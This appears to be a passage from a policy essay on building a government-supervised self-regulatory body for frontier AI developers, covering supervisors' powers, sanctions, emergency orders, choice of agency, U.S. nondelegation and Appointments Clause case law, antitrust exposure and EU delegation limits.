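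Some invented numbers show how likely intervention has to be. Suppose that over five years a weak rule would cost the industry 20, an adequate rule 100, and a government rule 300, because officials know less about the business and might overreact. If p is the chance that the supervisor replaces a weak rule, the expected cost of writing one is:

20 × (1 − p) + 300 × p = 20 + 280p

The industry prefers the adequate rule only if this is more than 100, so p must be above 80 ÷ 280, or about 29 per cent.

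This assumes that the supervisor acts at once. If it takes two years to act, the industry pays for the weak rule for two years and the government's rule for three, which costs 8 + 180 = 188 instead of 300. The chance of intervention must then exceed 80 ÷ 168, or about 48 per cent. With a delay of more than about three and a half years, the industry would write the weak rule even if it knew the government would eventually replace it.

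The supervisor must also leave adequate rules alone. If it has a 10 per cent chance of replacing an adequate rule, that rule's expected cost rises from 100 to 120, and the chance of replacing a weak rule must exceed 36 per cent for the threat to work. Thomas's limits on the supervisor's edits therefore protect the SRO and make the threat more effective.

The calculation treats the industry as one company, but individual members vote on the rule, and enough of them must take the threat seriously for it to pass. Suppose the adequate rule is unusually expensive for three of the eight developers, costing each of them 200 on the same scale. They would support it only if the chance of intervention were above 180 ÷ 280, or 64 per cent, and under a two-thirds rule those three could block it. This is another reason to let a board with an independent majority adopt the rules.

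Politics currently makes the threat weak. No agency has the power to replace an AI body's rules, so developers have to guess what Congress will do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The new Democratic majorities make a law more likely, and some Republicans may support one, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave its scope and timing uncertain. Creating a supervisor would not remove the political uncertainty, because a president who opposed regulation could tell it not to intervene.

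A lack of staff has a similar effect. A supervisor cannot credibly threaten to impose a test for biological risks if it cannot write one. European legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems even though the Commission had the power to write the missing specifications itself. The supervisor also needs expertise to notice that a rule is weak. If it sees only the body's summaries, it may approve a test that misses the main danger. The problem may get worse as models become more powerful, because such models are harder to oversee, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP.

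The supervisor would need a small testing team and access to the body's raw results. Congress could also write a simple default rule into the statute, to take effect on a fixed date unless the supervisor had approved a better one. For example, developers might have to withhold detailed biological assistance from the public until an approved test existed. The default might be clumsy, but it wouldn't depend on anyone having the staff or courage to impose it, and it would give developers good reason to finish the test.

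Frequent government intervention can undermine the industry body. Frazier explains that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after gaps in self-regulation became apparent. Control then gradually moved from the private bodies to the SEC, and the system came to require more approvals and procedures. If a government agency rewrote most of an AI industry body's rules, developers would have little reason to send their best engineers to help draft them.

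### Acting against the body itself

The U.S. Code lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action to make NERC comply, although Thomas writes that FERC cannot impose consequences when NERC responds inadequately to an order. The Code does not list the possible actions, and punishing NERC would not produce the missing standard.

The SEC has a clearer set of sanctions. It can censure an SRO, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to 12 months or revoke it. It can also remove a director or officer who wilfully breaks the rules or fails, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce them. An AI supervisor would probably find the power to remove a director the most useful, because if it suspended the only body that tested frontier models, it would have to stop every release or let every model through untested.

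Suspending a private body is more practical when several do the same work. Under the Obernolte draft, CAISI would license multiple auditors. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists serious failures of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance as grounds for revoking a licence. If an auditor lost its licence, the developers it audited could move to another, provided enough auditors existed.

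The government can also take over one of a body's jobs and leave the body the rest. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that 29 SROs run jointly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC considers the database necessary but its shared governance too hard to administer. Annual operating costs had grown to nearly $250 million before recent cuts. The SEC would run the existing system with money from Congress, and brokers could probably keep using the same reporting format.

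An AI supervisor could take over model testing in much the same way, but only if it could get the tests, equipment and people. The law could require the SRO to keep complete records of its tests and hand them over on request. An agency that relied on Congress for funding might still have to wait a year for the money to run the tests. Thomas proposes funding the SRO through a levy on computing power, and the statute could redirect part of that levy to the supervisor whenever it took over a job.

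### Sanctions for developers

When a developer breaks a rule, the regulator can choose its response using the enforcement pyramid that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which settles most cases. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines to suspending and finally revoking its licence. It moves back down when the company improves. Companies respond to persuasion partly because they know the regulator can impose these harsher penalties.

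Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak, because companies know the regulator will rarely dare to use it. The voluntary standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could have this problem if its main sanction is expelling a founder whose fees it needs.

Under Thomas's plan, the SRO's enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on repairs, and formal hearings would be rare. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions and leave heavier ones to the supervisor. The table applies this plan to Alder, the invented developer of Heron, but the table's last step goes beyond what Thomas describes.

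| Step | What it could mean for Alder | Who would impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed repairs | It fixes a weak safeguard by a set date | The SRO |
| Extra tests | Heron has a borderline result and must pass more tests | The SRO |
| Stricter monitoring | After repeated breaches, Alder must report on Heron's use every week | The SRO |
| Large fine | It pays more than it gained from the breach | The supervisor |
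| Suspension | It withdraws Heron until the model passes | The supervisor |
| Loss of market access | It may not offer any frontier model in the United States | The supervisor, subject to review by a court |

Frazier proposes a similar division of powers. Private bodies could research, write standards, test and audit, and could give a developer with a minor problem a provisional certificate and a deadline for fixing it. Partly for constitutional reasons, he would require a government agency to make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer, force it to disclose information, suspend a model or shut the company out of the market.

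The pyramid suits an industry in which most breaches are small and the regulator has time to learn how a company responds. For AI, the regulator should choose where to start on the pyramid based on the danger, then move down faster the more the developer cooperates. If Heron is already helping people make a weapon, for example, the supervisor should suspend it before trying persuasion.

### Why a fine may not be enough

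A developer might treat a fine as a cost of releasing a model. Suppose Heron would earn Alder $30 million a day in profit, and Alder releases it 30 days before it passes the required test. A fine of $10 million a day would take back $300 million of the $900 million Alder gained, leaving it $600 million better off. Customers who signed up during that month might also stay for years.

Bills now in Congress contain fines of about this size. The AI Kill Switch Act would set a maximum of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which would still leave Alder with $300 million in the example. The FRONTIER Act's maximum, according to PolicyRisk's summary, is $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for breaking an emergency order, though several violations on the same day could multiply the fine. That act also has criminal penalties for wilful breaches of emergency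 orders, including up to ten years in prison, which might worry an executive more than a fine that the company pays.

A fine has to be larger still if the developer might not get caught. Everyone would notice the release of Heron, but Alder could hide a bad test result or use the model internally. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion to remove the expected gain of $900 million. The European maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be only $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

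The supervisor could instead take away the developer's profit from the breach and add a fine. Or it could suspend the model, which has the advantage that the penalty grows with the model's value. If Heron still earned $30 million a day, a 30-day suspension would cancel the gain from a 30-day early release, so the suspension would have to last longer than 30 days to deter Alder. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, it would have to last longer than 60 days.

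Suspension also hurts customers who have built products on the model. If the danger is not immediate, the supervisor could first stop Alder from taking new customers and give existing ones time to switch. Suspending an open-weight model achieves little after release, so the supervisor would have to rely on large fines or on penalties for the people responsible. Thomas's licensed safety officers, for example, could lose their licences if they had signed off on a false test report.

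### Two enforcers and a right of appeal

Both FERC and the SEC can punish a company without waiting for the SRO. FERC can also act when it finds that a company "is about to" break a standard. An AI supervisor would need this power if a developer announced a release date before taking the required tests, since a penalty after the release might come too late.

Thomas thinks this concurrent enforcement would also make the SRO work harder to avoid losing control of cases to the supervisor. He adds that some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a rule that its rivals find expensive. That is true of a single case, but in a group of eight developers, each can expect to be investigated at some point, so they might all prefer a lenient SRO. The supervisor's independent power matters most when the members agree to go easy on one another.

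Two enforcers could also punish a developer twice for the same breach or give it conflicting instructions. The law could require the SRO to pause its case when the supervisor opens one, and require each to consider any fine the other has imposed.

In Thomas's plan, a developer could appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court. Existing law suggests how the supervisor's review might work. A penalty from NERC cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC reports it to FERC, and the company has 30 days to ask FERC to review it. Asking for a review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. The same rule applies to SRO sanctions under review by the SEC, which must have a quick procedure for deciding whether to suspend them.

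The SEC can also reduce or cancel a sanction that is excessive or that burdens competition unnecessarily. A developer would value being able to appeal on the second ground if its rivals funded the industry body.

An AI law would need different rules for fines and suspensions. A developer can get a fine back if it wins, so it loses little by paying while it appeals. A model that is suspended for six months may be out of date by the time a court restores it. But if an appeal automatically pauses the suspension, every suspended developer will appeal. Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a developer may offer its model with interim safeguards during an appeal. Alder, for example, might be allowed to keep selling Heron with its biological abilities switched off, unless the supervisor showed that this would not contain the danger.

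### Emergency orders

Some dangers are too urgent to wait for an SRO hearing. The FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict a frontier model when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe. PolicyRisk says the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could get a quick hearing at which the responsible cabinet secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

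No other federal power could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. For example, the government could not cite an imminent catastrophe to impose export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June. Officials might still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government, so developers would get less protection than it first appears.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill, becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January and wants Congress to pass it before then. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers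 only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Neither order would depend on an industry body doing its job. The law should still require an AI SRO to tell the government about a dangerous test result within hours, even if the developer disputes it.

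### Which agency should be the supervisor?

Congress would have to give these powers to an agency. The Treasury plan reportedly names the SEC, but other agencies also supervise SROs. FERC supervises NERC, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association. The SEC has the most experience, and Claims Journal reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering going public within a year. Going public would let the SEC regulate what they tell investors, but would not help it judge a biological test.

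Security clearances would matter more for an AI SRO than for any existing one. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a test of a frontier model could reveal a new way to attack computer networks, while examining a stockbroker has never produced a national security asset. Staff without clearances might not be able to design such a test or read its results. But if intelligence agencies ran the whole system, outsiders would find it hard to check their decisions, and the Council also warns against this.

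In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican colleague, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the National Security Agency (NSA) would review models before release. The government would have up to 60 days for a review, and a developer could generally release its model only after following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews.

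Thomas compares the candidates mainly on expertise and fit for the job. The table adds each one's probable access to secrets.

| Candidate | Expertise | Clearances | President's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Best at supervising SROs, weak on AI | Lacks the arrangements needed for cyber and biological tests | Can remove commissioners |
| Commerce, with CAISI | Already tests frontier models, but has few staff | Could rely on the NSA, as in Gottheimer's bill | Direct, through the secretary |
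| Treasury | Knows finance, has little connection with AI technology | Has cleared staff, mostly for financial intelligence | Direct, through the secretary |
| Energy | Has scientists at the National Laboratories, but no regulatory culture | Extensive, because of its nuclear weapons work | Direct, through the secretary |
| A new agency | Would have to recruit | Would have to arrange them from scratch | Can probably remove its heads |

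Thomas favors Commerce for the supervisory role. CAISI's model testers and its work coordinating agencies would move to the supervisor, while its standards work would stay at NIST. He admits that Commerce traditionally promotes industry, but expects politics to sway any supervisor. He rejects a committee of several agencies as too cumbersome and thinks a new agency could take years to set up.

Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new agency because they want it not only to supervise frontier developers but also to encourage competition and protect personal data across the technology industry, which they think Congress has put off regulating for decades. That broader role may be a good idea, but it would make the law harder to pass, and an AI SRO needs a supervisor sooner. Congress could first give the supervision to Commerce and later move the staff to a new agency.

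Frazier would divide supervision by type of risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a private body for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services another for biological risks. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for all tests. Each supervisor would know its subject, and a model built for one narrow purpose would face fewer tests.

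This would work less well for the models that matter most. Heron can write software and answer questions about biology, so Alder would deal with several bodies and supervisors, any of which might delay it. No existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control. The agencies could instead lend experts to a single supervisor, which would get much of the same knowledge without giving Alder several sets of instructions.

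Thomas relies on the SRO's board, whose members the president could not remove, to limit political interference. That protects the board's decisions. But the supervisor needs the power to replace the SRO's rules and punish developers directly, and a president could use both powers against a company he disliked. Courts could overturn a rule or penalty that lacked a good reason. They are much more reluctant to order an agency to act, so a president who wanted to help the industry could leave a weak rule in place. A default rule in the statute would give some protection against that, because it would take effect even if the supervisor did nothing.

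## Is such delegation lawful?

Even if Congress gave a supervisor all these powers, a court might strike down the scheme, because American courts limit how much government power a private body may use. A purely voluntary body uses no government power, so the Constitution hardly affects it, but antitrust law restricts agreements among its members, who are competitors.

### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

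The constitutional limit is the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private bodies from exercising government power without an agency's supervision. The doctrine draws heavily on two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including companies that had opposed them. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the majority's interests might conflict with those of the companies it was regulating. An AI law would have much the same defect if it gave developers votes in proportion to their compute and let 67 per cent of the votes bind everyone without government approval.

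In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a different arrangement. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), the federal government's lawyers, explain in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The boards were subordinate to the commission, which ultimately determined the prices.

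The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a subsidy programme for telephone and internet services. The company must follow the FCC's rules, and anyone it harms can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. According to Legis1, the FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget. Legis1 describes the Court's standard as permissive. A private body's recommendations can take effect only if the agency approves them, but the agency may approve them freely. A supervisor that approved every test the AI industry sent it might therefore satisfy the Constitution while doing little for safety.

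### What the horseracing cases decided

The closest precedent for an AI SRO is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit body that Congress authorised in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority, whose board has four members from the industry and five from outside.

Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this put the Authority, a private body, above the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have both accepted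 the amended rulemaking system.

The two courts disagree about enforcement. Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) objected that the Authority can investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without the FTC's agreement. The FTC can review a fine later, but Duncan thinks the private body has already enforced the law by then. Similarly, he argues, if a city let car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the speed limit even if the police reviewed the tickets afterwards.

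Settlements strengthen his argument. The Authority fined one woman $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She settled during her appeal, so the FTC never ruled on the case.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement system on 17 December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC controls enforcement because it can rewrite the Authority's procedures and decide any disciplinary case afresh. Sauer and colleagues defend that view with the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion. They argue that the Authority's decision is therefore, in practice, only a recommendation.

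The horseracing example works for AI only if the supervisor can examine the evidence as easily as the FTC can watch a race. The supervisor would need the full record of a model's test and the equipment to run the test again.

The Supreme Court has yet to settle the disagreement. In June 2025 it told the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their rulings in light of *Consumers' Research*, and the Fifth and Sixth each reached the same result as before. The government and the Authority asked the Court in August 2026 to hear the Fifth Circuit case. Their petitions were pending on 28 August, and no later order had come to light by early December. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported in mid-2026 that the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again and that the racing law remained in effect, although an injunction limited its enforcement in Louisiana.

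### Expulsion before review

The D.C. Circuit dealt with a narrower problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage firm, to stop charging customers unreasonable fees. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA then accused Alpine of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and began fast-track proceedings to expel the firm. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC only after losing its membership.

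In November 2024 the court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but did not stop the rest of the case. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it would force Alpine to close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling could not undo that. The court's ruling was a preliminary one about which side would probably win.

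FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the district court later dismissed the firm's constitutional challenge. FINRA won a separate case in the Sixth Circuit in March 2026, though Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* calls that win procedural. None of these rulings establishes that FINRA's whole structure is constitutional.

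### What an AI body would need

Under these cases, an AI body can do much technical work alone. The safest design would follow the strictest ruling on each power.

| What the body does | What the courts have said | Safest design for an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Writes rules | The Fifth and Sixth Circuits accept this if the agency has the final word | The supervisor approves every rule and can amend it |
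| Investigates and demands records | The Fifth Circuit requires agency control; the Sixth accepts control through rules and later review | The supervisor authorises each investigation and can stop it or take it over |
| Fines a developer | The same disagreement | No fine is due until the supervisor has confirmed it |
| Shuts a developer out of the market | The D.C. Circuit requires review before an expulsion that would close a business | The ban begins only after the supervisor's review |
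| Tests a model and reports the result | No ruling in these cases forbids it | The body can work alone, and the supervisor decides what follows from the result |

Thomas's plan already meets the first of these conditions, but its enforcement provisions are more open to challenge. Letting the supervisor bring its own cases alongside the SRO may not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which objected that the FTC could neither start an investigation nor overrule the Authority's decision to start one. By Duncan's reasoning, when the SRO settles a case through agreed repairs, as Thomas prefers, a private body has enforced the law without official review. The supervisor could solve this by signing each settlement.

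Frazier warns in his Cato Institute article that such controls could deprive an SRO of the speed that justifies having one. But they would slow an AI SRO's enforcement only slightly. An AI SRO with a dozen members might have only a few serious cases a year, and a supervisor able to rerun a biological test could also review the charges in those cases. The horseracing Authority, by contrast, had published 3,307 rulings by June 2026, and the FTC could hardly have approved each one in advance without many more staff.

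Rule changes are harder to handle. The FTC has 60 days from publication to approve a horseracing rule. If an AI supervisor took as long to approve a test that changed every quarter, each version would be in effect for only about a month before it was due to be replaced. The supervisor could instead approve what a test must measure and the result a model must reach, then let the industry body write new questions within those limits, while keeping the power to withdraw any question. This resembles the FCC's arrangement, since the private body would be carrying out rules that the agency had made.

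An AI law could speed up rule approval by copying securities law, under which a proposed rule takes effect if the SEC misses its deadline. This would be risky even for stricter tests, because a private rule would bind a developer without any official having approved it. The law could also speed up the response to a failed test by letting the industry body hold back the model for 14 days. A developer could survive that delay more easily than Alpine could survive expulsion, but the Fifth Circuit might still object to a private order. Congress could avoid this problem by forbidding release until the supervisor has had 14 days to act on the test results. The statute would then impose the delay, and the industry body would only supply the evidence. The supervisor could use its own power to suspend a model already on sale while it reviewed the body's recommendation.

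Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment, is another reason to keep competitors out of individual cases. The Fifth Circuit rejected a due process claim against the horseracing Authority after the trial judge found no proof that its directors had a financial interest in regulating their competitors. A developer accused by an AI body might easily find such proof if executives from two rival laboratories were to vote on the developer's appeal.

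### Is FINRA itself unconstitutional?

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, thinks no such design can work. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, its lawyer Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires people who hold significant federal power to be appointed through a set process, usually nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA examines firms, writes rules and enforces federal law, but nobody appointed its staff that way. If FINRA is unlawful, a copy of it for AI would be too.

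The usual answer is that the Appointments Clause does not apply to private bodies. The Fifth Circuit accepted this for the horseracing Authority, whose directors the government does not appoint. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* replies that calling a body private should not exempt it, because Congress could then escape many constitutional limits by giving government power to a corporation.

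That reply is strong, but giving more decisions to a properly appointed official would weaken the claim that the private body's staff are federal officers, because the staff would have less power. The controls needed to satisfy the Fifth Circuit on enforcement would help defeat this claim too. They would not satisfy Morgan completely, since he objects even to private people writing rules and examining firms. But no court in these cases has adopted his view. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim, and the D.C. Circuit did not decide it.

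Morgan's argument is still a practical risk, because a government might decline to defend the body. Quinn Emanuel notes that the Trump administration opposed Alpine's appeal to the Supreme Court only by arguing that the case was at too early a stage, without defending FINRA's structure. In August 2026, however, the administration defended the horseracing law.

### The president's power of removal

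*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump fired in 2025. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. Thomas writes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A law could still call an AI supervisor independent and give its heads fixed terms, but those heads would have little protection if they refused a president's request.

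Under the nondelegation cases, the supervisor makes the final decision on every rule and serious penalty. After the ruling, the president can replace the people who make those decisions. The SRO's board can propose rules that a president dislikes, but it cannot put them into force.

Whether the president could also remove the board members probably depends on how they are chosen. Sitting on the board of a private non-profit organisation would not be enough to protect them, though Thomas thinks it would. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, as a non-profit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. In a 2010 case, both sides accepted that its members were federal officers, and the Supreme Court held that the SEC must be able to remove them at will. After *Slaughter*, the president controls the SEC commissioners who hold that power.

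An AI board that chose its own members would look more like the horseracing Authority and would probably be safe from removal. But if the government appointed none of the members, it would have less control over the board, which could weaken the defence against a nondelegation claim. Alpine used this tension in its lawsuit. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), Alpine argued that FINRA had too much delegated power if it was private, and violated the Appointments Clause if it was governmental.

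Thomas's plan manages the tension fairly well by letting the supervisor veto new governors without choosing them. But his suggestion that Congress might name the first independent governors in the statute is risky. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Congress cannot appoint federal officers itself, so the appointments would be invalid if a court later decided that the governors were officers. A selection committee could choose them instead of Congress, but that would not make their appointments valid if they were officers.

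A supervisor's power to remove a governor for wilful misconduct, like the SEC's power over FINRA's directors, would also need limits, because a president could invent the misconduct. The law should require a hearing and let the governor stay in office until a court has reviewed the reasons, except in an emergency.

### When safety rules look like a cartel

A developer can lawfully delay its own model for as long as it likes, but the Sherman Act of 1890 applies when competitors agree to restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

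An agreement on release dates would keep a better product from customers and spare each developer the risk of releasing later than its rivals. A plaintiff would call it a limit on output. The Justice Department made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution controls, partly by introducing new devices on a common date. The companies settled before trial.

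Developers would reply that they were slowing down for safety. That defence failed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, since Congress had already chosen competition. Amodei's case for a slowdown similarly relies on the claim that competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe. That claim may give Congress an excellent reason to act but still fail as a defence in court.

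Agreements on common tests are much safer. A shared standard saves each developer from inventing its own and lets customers compare models, so courts usually apply the rule of reason. But the companies must not use the standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to defeat a proposal to approve plastic pipes, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court denied the leading steel company immunity, even though many governments adopted the association's code as law. The Court accepted that private standards can help consumers when fair procedures keep interested companies from distorting them.

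An AI body could face a similar case if makers of closed models wrote a test that open-weight models could not pass. The test might be justified, because people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. The body would need technical evidence to support the test, preferably from people who do not sell closed models.

### What would protect the companies?

A statute would give the most reliable protection. It could let developers agree on safety tests, share information about dangerous abilities and follow a slowdown ordered by the supervisor. It should exclude agreements on prices, customers and wages, which have nothing to do with safety. The exemption must also cover private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times its loss. If customers proved that an unlawful joint delay had cost them $400 million, the developers could owe $1.2 billion, and a court could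 order any one of them to pay the full amount.

Close federal supervision can sometimes protect an SRO from antitrust suits even without an express exemption. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court let the broker sue, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune because the SEC had authority over them and had actively used it. Federal review of an AI SRO's rules and decisions would therefore reduce the antitrust risk as well as the constitutional one. An express exemption would still be better, since developers would not have to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether they were immune.

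States can also protect private regulation from antitrust law, but only if they actively supervise it. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity because no state official had supervised that decision. To protect an AI body run by developers, a state would need an official with no stake in the industry to review the body's decisions and be able to change them, since recognising the body in a statute would not be enough.

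The Defense Production Act could provide antitrust protection sooner, as Thomas proposes. For an agreement between companies to qualify, the president must find that conditions exist that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Companies then have a defence to antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement, but not for deals made outside it. In 2020 the government used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

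An agreement to test models for cyber and biological dangers would fit this law fairly well. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, since opponents would argue that slower AI development weakens national defence. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, distrusts AI companies' requests for exemptions. He could not veto the agreement, but his opposition would make approval less likely.

Informal support from the White House gives no such defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about their plan to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. That same month, it upheld the coal producers' proposals in *Adkins*, where a government commission set the final prices under a law. The signatories of the White House Accord are closer to the oil companies, because they have the president's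 signature but Congress has not authorised any agreement among them to restrain competition.

### A Standards Authority with no government role

The voluntary body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would raise almost no nondelegation problem, because it would have no government power, but it would have the least antitrust protection of any plan. The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the Authority does. The Moroccan news site Le360 (2026) is therefore too broad in reporting that even a body created by the industry alone would need a law, partly to avoid accusations of collusion.

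| Activity | Antitrust risk without a government role | How the founders could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests that any developer may use | Low | Include outside experts and rivals, and publish the reasons for each test |
| Certifying auditors | Moderate | Apply the same criteria to every auditor, with an independent appeal |
| Requiring members to hold back a model that fails | Substantial | Report the result and let each developer decide alone |
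| Agreeing on release dates or a slowdown | High | Obtain a statute or a Defense Production Act agreement first |

Under a 2004 law, if a standards body notifies the government and uses open and balanced procedures, a successful plaintiff can recover only the plaintiff's actual loss from it, instead of three times as much. The law does not protect the companies that take part, and a body whose three founders write the standards for everyone might not count as balanced. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has complained that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone. A rival that failed one of the body's tests could make the same argument in court.

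Le360 reports that David Sacks has warned of an AI cartel and wants each company to act independently, even if that means being the only one to slow down. Acting independently would be lawful, but it would not remove the competitive pressure that led Amodei to ask for coordination. The companies could publish their own limits and hope that others adopt similar ones. They should not privately promise to follow if a rival goes first, because a court could treat that promise as an agreement.

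### European limits

European law on delegation is similar. In *Meroni* (1958), the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. Later judgments have been more flexible about delegation to public EU agencies.

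In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a case about defective stone in an Irish building, the Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone as part of EU law, even though a private association had written it. It reasoned partly that the Commission requests and recognises such standards. In 2024 the Court ruled that the public interest required free access to harmonised standards that a group had requested from the Commission. A standards body that writes rules for frontier models may therefore have to defend its text before EU judges and give up the income from selling it.

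The AI Act mostly respects these limits, because the Commission decides whether to recognise a standard or approve a code. Google hopes that other governments will automatically accept a FARO's approval. That would be harder to reconcile with the limits, because the Commission would be leaving a judgement about acceptable risk to a private American body that it does not supervise. The Commission could accept the body's test results as evidence, but it would need to keep the power to reach a different decision about the model.

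## Which developers would gain and which would lose?

Even an industry body that survives every legal challenge can write rules that favor some developers over others. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that the leading AI companies had no consensus on standards, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The companies have commercial reasons to disagree, because a rule that barely affects one of them may force another to give up its best product.

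### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake can afford to lobby, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to bother. His argument became the classic account of regulatory capture, and it mainly explains how an industry gains at the public's expense.

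Companies can also use regulation against each other. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one. The large company loses money first and may never get it back. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they produce less, and the large company can immediately charge more or take their customers, even if no rival closes. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

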